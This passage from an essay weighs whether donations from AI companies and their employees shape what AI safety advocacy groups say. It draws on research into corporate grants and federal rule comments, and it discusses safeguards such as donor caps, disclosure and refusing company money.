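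Some of the companies' harshest critics are former employees. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. People like Coxon and Adler know what happens inside the companies and can no longer lose their jobs there for speaking out.

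Most employees can start giving away their shares in the spring, so advocacy groups have until then to decide what they will accept. They could publish the percentage of their income that comes from AI companies' staff and investors, cap it, and sell donated shares as soon as they arrive. According to Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an effective altruist charity that funds research on wild animals, the movement's charities learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder after the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest backers, went to prison for fraud.

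## Does company money change what advocacy groups say?

Groups deciding whether to accept money from AI companies or their staff can learn from older industries, which have funded non-profits for decades. The best evidence comes from public comments on rules proposed by US federal agencies. Before an agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Companies and non-profits both send comments, and anyone can read them.

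### Donations and comments on US rules

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments on federal rules with companies' charitable grants. They started with 1,397 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, and found their foundations' grants in tax returns. They then collected comments from 2003 to 2016, including 16,008 by the companies and 52,488 by about 11,000 non-profits that had received at least one grant.

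The researchers first asked whether a non-profit is more likely to comment on the same rule as a company shortly after the company gives it money. A drug company and a health charity will often comment on the same rules even without a donation, so the researchers compared each pair across different years. In an average year, about 175 of every 100,000 possible pairs commented on the same rule. With a donation that year or the year before, that number was about 133 higher, an increase of 76%. The increase was still 46% after they allowed for years in which a company or non-profit was unusually active. In that stricter comparison, donations made the year after the comments were not associated with an increase.

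Next they measured how similar the two comments were, using software that compares their words and gives extra weight to rare ones. The same pair's comments were more similar after a recent donation, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This effect is small. It would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd, if the scores follow a bell curve. The result is also statistically weak, since it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

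The third result concerns regulators, who publish a discussion of the comments when they issue a final rule. That discussion was closer to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, if a recent recipient of the company's money had also commented. Agencies that usually name commenters cited such companies 33% more often, but the citation effect across all agencies was much smaller. The researchers did not compare the comments with the legal text of the rules, so their results show that these companies got more attention from regulators, but not that they got the rules they wanted.

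It is hard to conclude that the donations caused any of this, because companies did not hand out grants at random and could also have reached the agencies in ways that left no record. Controlling for lobbying expenditure made almost no difference, but the researchers could only estimate how much each company spent lobbying each agency. They also scored how negative each comment was about the rule, and found that donations did not bring the two sides closer in tone. They take this as evidence that recipients weren't using similar words to argue the opposite, but it also means that the study's only test of attitude found no movement towards the donor.

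The companies' motives are clearer in some of the cases that Bertrand and colleagues collected. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several states, but dropped the campaign in 2010 after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The Florida branch of the NAACP, which had received $225,000 from an electricity company, sent regulators comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. These cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and journalism, which tend to uncover the worst behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

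*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied corporate charity as a way to please politicians. It found that a company's foundation gave more to charities in a legislator's district when the legislator joined committees that mattered to the company. Giving fell when an established legislator left Congress. A non-profit was more than four times as likely to receive a grant if a politician sat on its board.

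One estimate of how much corporate charity is political comes from comparing it with companies' campaign contributions, which are assumed to be entirely political. Campaign contributions responded to a legislator's committee seats with an elasticity of 0.637, compared with 0.040 for charitable giving. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a political share of 6.3%, or about $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that companies gave in 2014. This assumes that a committee seat increases the usefulness of both kinds of giving by the same degree. If it increases the usefulness of campaign contributions twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6%.

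This evidence is less directly relevant to AI safety groups because both studies cover only corporate foundations. The researchers couldn't trace direct gifts from companies or large gifts from executives, which are the main kinds of company-linked money that AI safety groups receive or expect. *Hall of Mirrors* also suggests that donations have less effect on research and policy organisations than on other non-profits, which would be good news for AI safety groups, but the result is only marginally significant.

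### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry influences American AI policy: two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of whom worked in Europe. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the six channels of influence that interviewees named most often, and donations for comparison.

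| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers, or supply computing they can't afford | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold awkward facts and publicise good examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
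| Media capture | Pay for content and host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund candidates, or offer officials perks such as speaking engagements | 4 |

Most of these channels don't require a company to give an advocacy group anything. A group that refuses all company money can still end up discussing the risks companies prefer to discuss, or relying on facts that only companies can supply. The count for donations is low partly because the interviews took place before the 2026 election campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents, so it doesn't show what the industry as a whole wanted.

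Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think this had already happened to American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it made little sense to talk about regulatory barriers when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample was small and not random, and the study reports informed opinions about influence and does not measure it.

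*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in news articles, most often attempts to shape the public debate or get around existing laws. News articles can show the range of tactics, but not how common each one is.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

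This is mildly reassuring, but Tran and colleagues sorted the commenters by type of organisation, so company-funded civil society groups were counted with the rest. Someone could repeat the *Hall of Mirrors* test for AI by matching these comments with donations, but this would be difficult for 501(c)(4) groups such as Public First Action, which can keep their donors' names private.

### Three explanations for agreement

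In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Even if all these links are real, they don't show that the money changed any group's message, because a donor and a group can agree for other reasons.

The first explanation is that the money changed what the group says, which Bertrand and colleagues call the "comments-for-sale" view. It does not require a bribe, because a group may censor itself.

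A group may also share its donor's views because the donor chose a group that already agreed. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs". *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes the same argument about scientists, and adds that funded scientists publish more and win promotion, so their views gain prestige over time.

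A company's choice of which groups to fund can mislead policymakers even if no group changes its views. Suppose five groups want a stricter AI bill and five want a milder one, but none can afford to comment without a grant. A company funds the five that want a milder bill, and two of the others find money elsewhere. Legislators then hear from five groups on one side and two on the other, and may think that most independent experts want a milder bill.

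The third explanation is that the company and the advocacy group want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". In his example, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they made money when legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

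*Hall of Mirrors* has a good modern example, although it does not use Yandle's term. Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which helps poorer families get housing and credit. A year later, both opposed parts of a mortgage rule that they said would require buyers to make large deposits. The bank wanted to lend with fewer restrictions, and the institute wanted its members to be able to buy homes. The institute might well have written the same comment without the grant.

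*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the common suspicion that large AI developers support safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing ones. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which most interviewees feared weak regulation, but it is weaker evidence about the companies of late 2026, which have far more revenue to protect. One interviewee also described a cheaper strategy, in which a company gets its existing practices written into law so that it has little to change while its competitors have to catch up.

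Each explanation predicts something different:

| | Money changes the group | Donor chooses an ally | Same rule, different reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Group and donor disagree | They already agree | They agree on this rule, perhaps on little else |
| After the gift | Group moves towards the donor | Group says the same things more often | Group says the same things |
| If the gifts stop | Group may move back | Group keeps its view but is heard less | Group keeps its view |
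| If a new proposal would hurt the donor | Group stays quiet | Group supports it if that fits its earlier views | The alliance breaks up |

The last row is the most useful for judging a group from outside, since agreement is only informative when someone loses something by agreeing. Comparing a funded group with similar groups that received no company money also helps. If all of them soften their demands in the same month, the cause is probably a change in politics rather than a donation.

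Bertrand and colleagues found that comments from the same company and non-profit became more alike just after the company donated, even within fairly narrow subjects. They think selection alone could explain this only if companies were remarkably precise at finding non-profits that happened to agree with them at that moment. This is a reasonable argument, but companies employ people in Washington to follow upcoming rules and look for allies, so they may be quite good at finding such non-profits. The increase in commenting on the same rules is strong evidence that money affects which groups take part, but the evidence that it changes what they say is weaker.

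The first two explanations can be hard to separate. Peabody Coal regularly gave money to the NAACP's St. Louis branch but stopped after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the environmental regulator. According to the branch, the company said, "We only give money to our friends". Peabody was choosing its allies, but every other group it funded could now see that criticism could end its funding.

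AI safety groups could soon provide a better test. Before large gifts of Anthropic shares begin in the spring, researchers could record what each group says about pauses, liability and Anthropic itself, then see whether the groups that receive large gifts change their positions more than those that don't. This would not be a proper experiment, because the donors would choose the recipients, but it would establish the groups' stated positions before the money came.

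### Which safeguards work

An advocacy group that refuses donations from AI companies, as FLI does by rule, can't be threatened with losing them. No other safeguard removes this problem so completely, but refusal doesn't address company influence through channels other than donations.

**Capping a donor's share.** If a group caps each donor at 10% of its budget, it can probably lose an angry donor without laying off many people. *Hall of Mirrors* doesn't show whether 10% is the right number, because its main tests record whether a company gave anything, not how much of the recipient's income it supplied. A cap is also easy to defeat by accident. Ten employees of the same AI company could each give 8%, and the group would get 80% of its money from people with the same financial interest without breaking its rule. To prevent this, it would need to count such donors together.

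The Partnership on AI takes its main company gifts as unrestricted grants to keep companies from having undue influence over its agenda, according to *Regulating Reality* (2025), by one of its employees. But Coca-Cola's foundation also made an unrestricted gift when it gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, and after the gift it called the evidence "unclear". One case can't prove that the gift caused the change, but it suggests that a lack of conditions is weak protection if the group hopes for another grant. A donor gives up more power by paying several years' money at the start than by making an unrestricted gift each year.

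Much of the harm described in *Hall of Mirrors* occurs because regulators don't know about the grants and so treat two linked comments as independent. The foundations had reported all of these grants in public tax returns, but an official reading a comment was very unlikely to look there. Disclosure is therefore much more useful in the comment or report itself than in an annual filing. Many policy papers lack such disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that one prominent AI policy paper did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

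Disclosure can also lead a group's own members to hold it to account. GLAAD, an LGBT advocacy group, supported AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile without telling the regulator that it had received money from AT&T. After the press reported the funding, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. Still, most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency would be enough to limit the industry's influence. A legislator who learns that a company funded a report still has to work out whether the report is wrong.

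A group can insist on a contract that lets it publish its findings without the donor's approval. This would stop a company from suppressing an unfavorable result, but it would not help if the group had stopped writing things the donor would want to block, or had let the company do the writing, as happened in several of the best-documented cases. For example, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer edited the mission statement of an anti-obesity network that the company funded. The contract should also let the group name its funder, which Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI over FrontierMath did not at first allow.

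A director with a conflict of interest should leave the room, as the case of the oil company Mobil shows. A Mobil employee sat on the board of the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, and Mobil took credit in an internal document for a 1989 board resolution against making alternative fuels compulsory. Recusal might have prevented that, or at least made it harder. Recusal works when one or two people have the conflict, but if the whole organisation depends on the donor, the remaining directors have the same reason to be careful.

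The evidence for all six safeguards comes mostly from individual cases and reasoning about incentives, so their relative value is uncertain. Refusing company money is probably the best choice for a group that grades companies or campaigns against them, if it can afford to. For other groups, a cap that counts connected donors together and disclosure in every publication are so small a burden that they have little excuse for not adopting both.

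### What refusal costs

FLI can refuse company money because it has an endowment, but most groups have to replace what they turn down. A group that turns down $1 million might lose five researchers, and the companies it watches would hardly notice the saving. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that without steady, independent funding, civil society groups can't keep the staff and expertise they need to follow technical standards or check whether regulators enforce the rules. It adds that American foundations have become a less secure alternative because the Trump administration has challenged some of their work while cutting public funding.

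Refusing company money can also make selection worse. If the strictest groups turn down the money and the milder ones accept it, the milder ones will publish more reports and attend more hearings. Officials then hear more from the side that companies prefer, even though each group has acted honestly. For this reason, Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the whole field as well as better ethics rules. But in AI safety, many of the richest sympathetic donors made their fortunes from AI companies.

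A group that refuses company support usually loses less in access than in money. Most of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index answered its questions, though the institute takes nothing from them. A group loses more by refusing when it needs something that only a company can provide, such as an unreleased model to test or enough computing power to study one. A testing group could accept only the model and pay for the computing itself, but it would then need to raise more money elsewhere.
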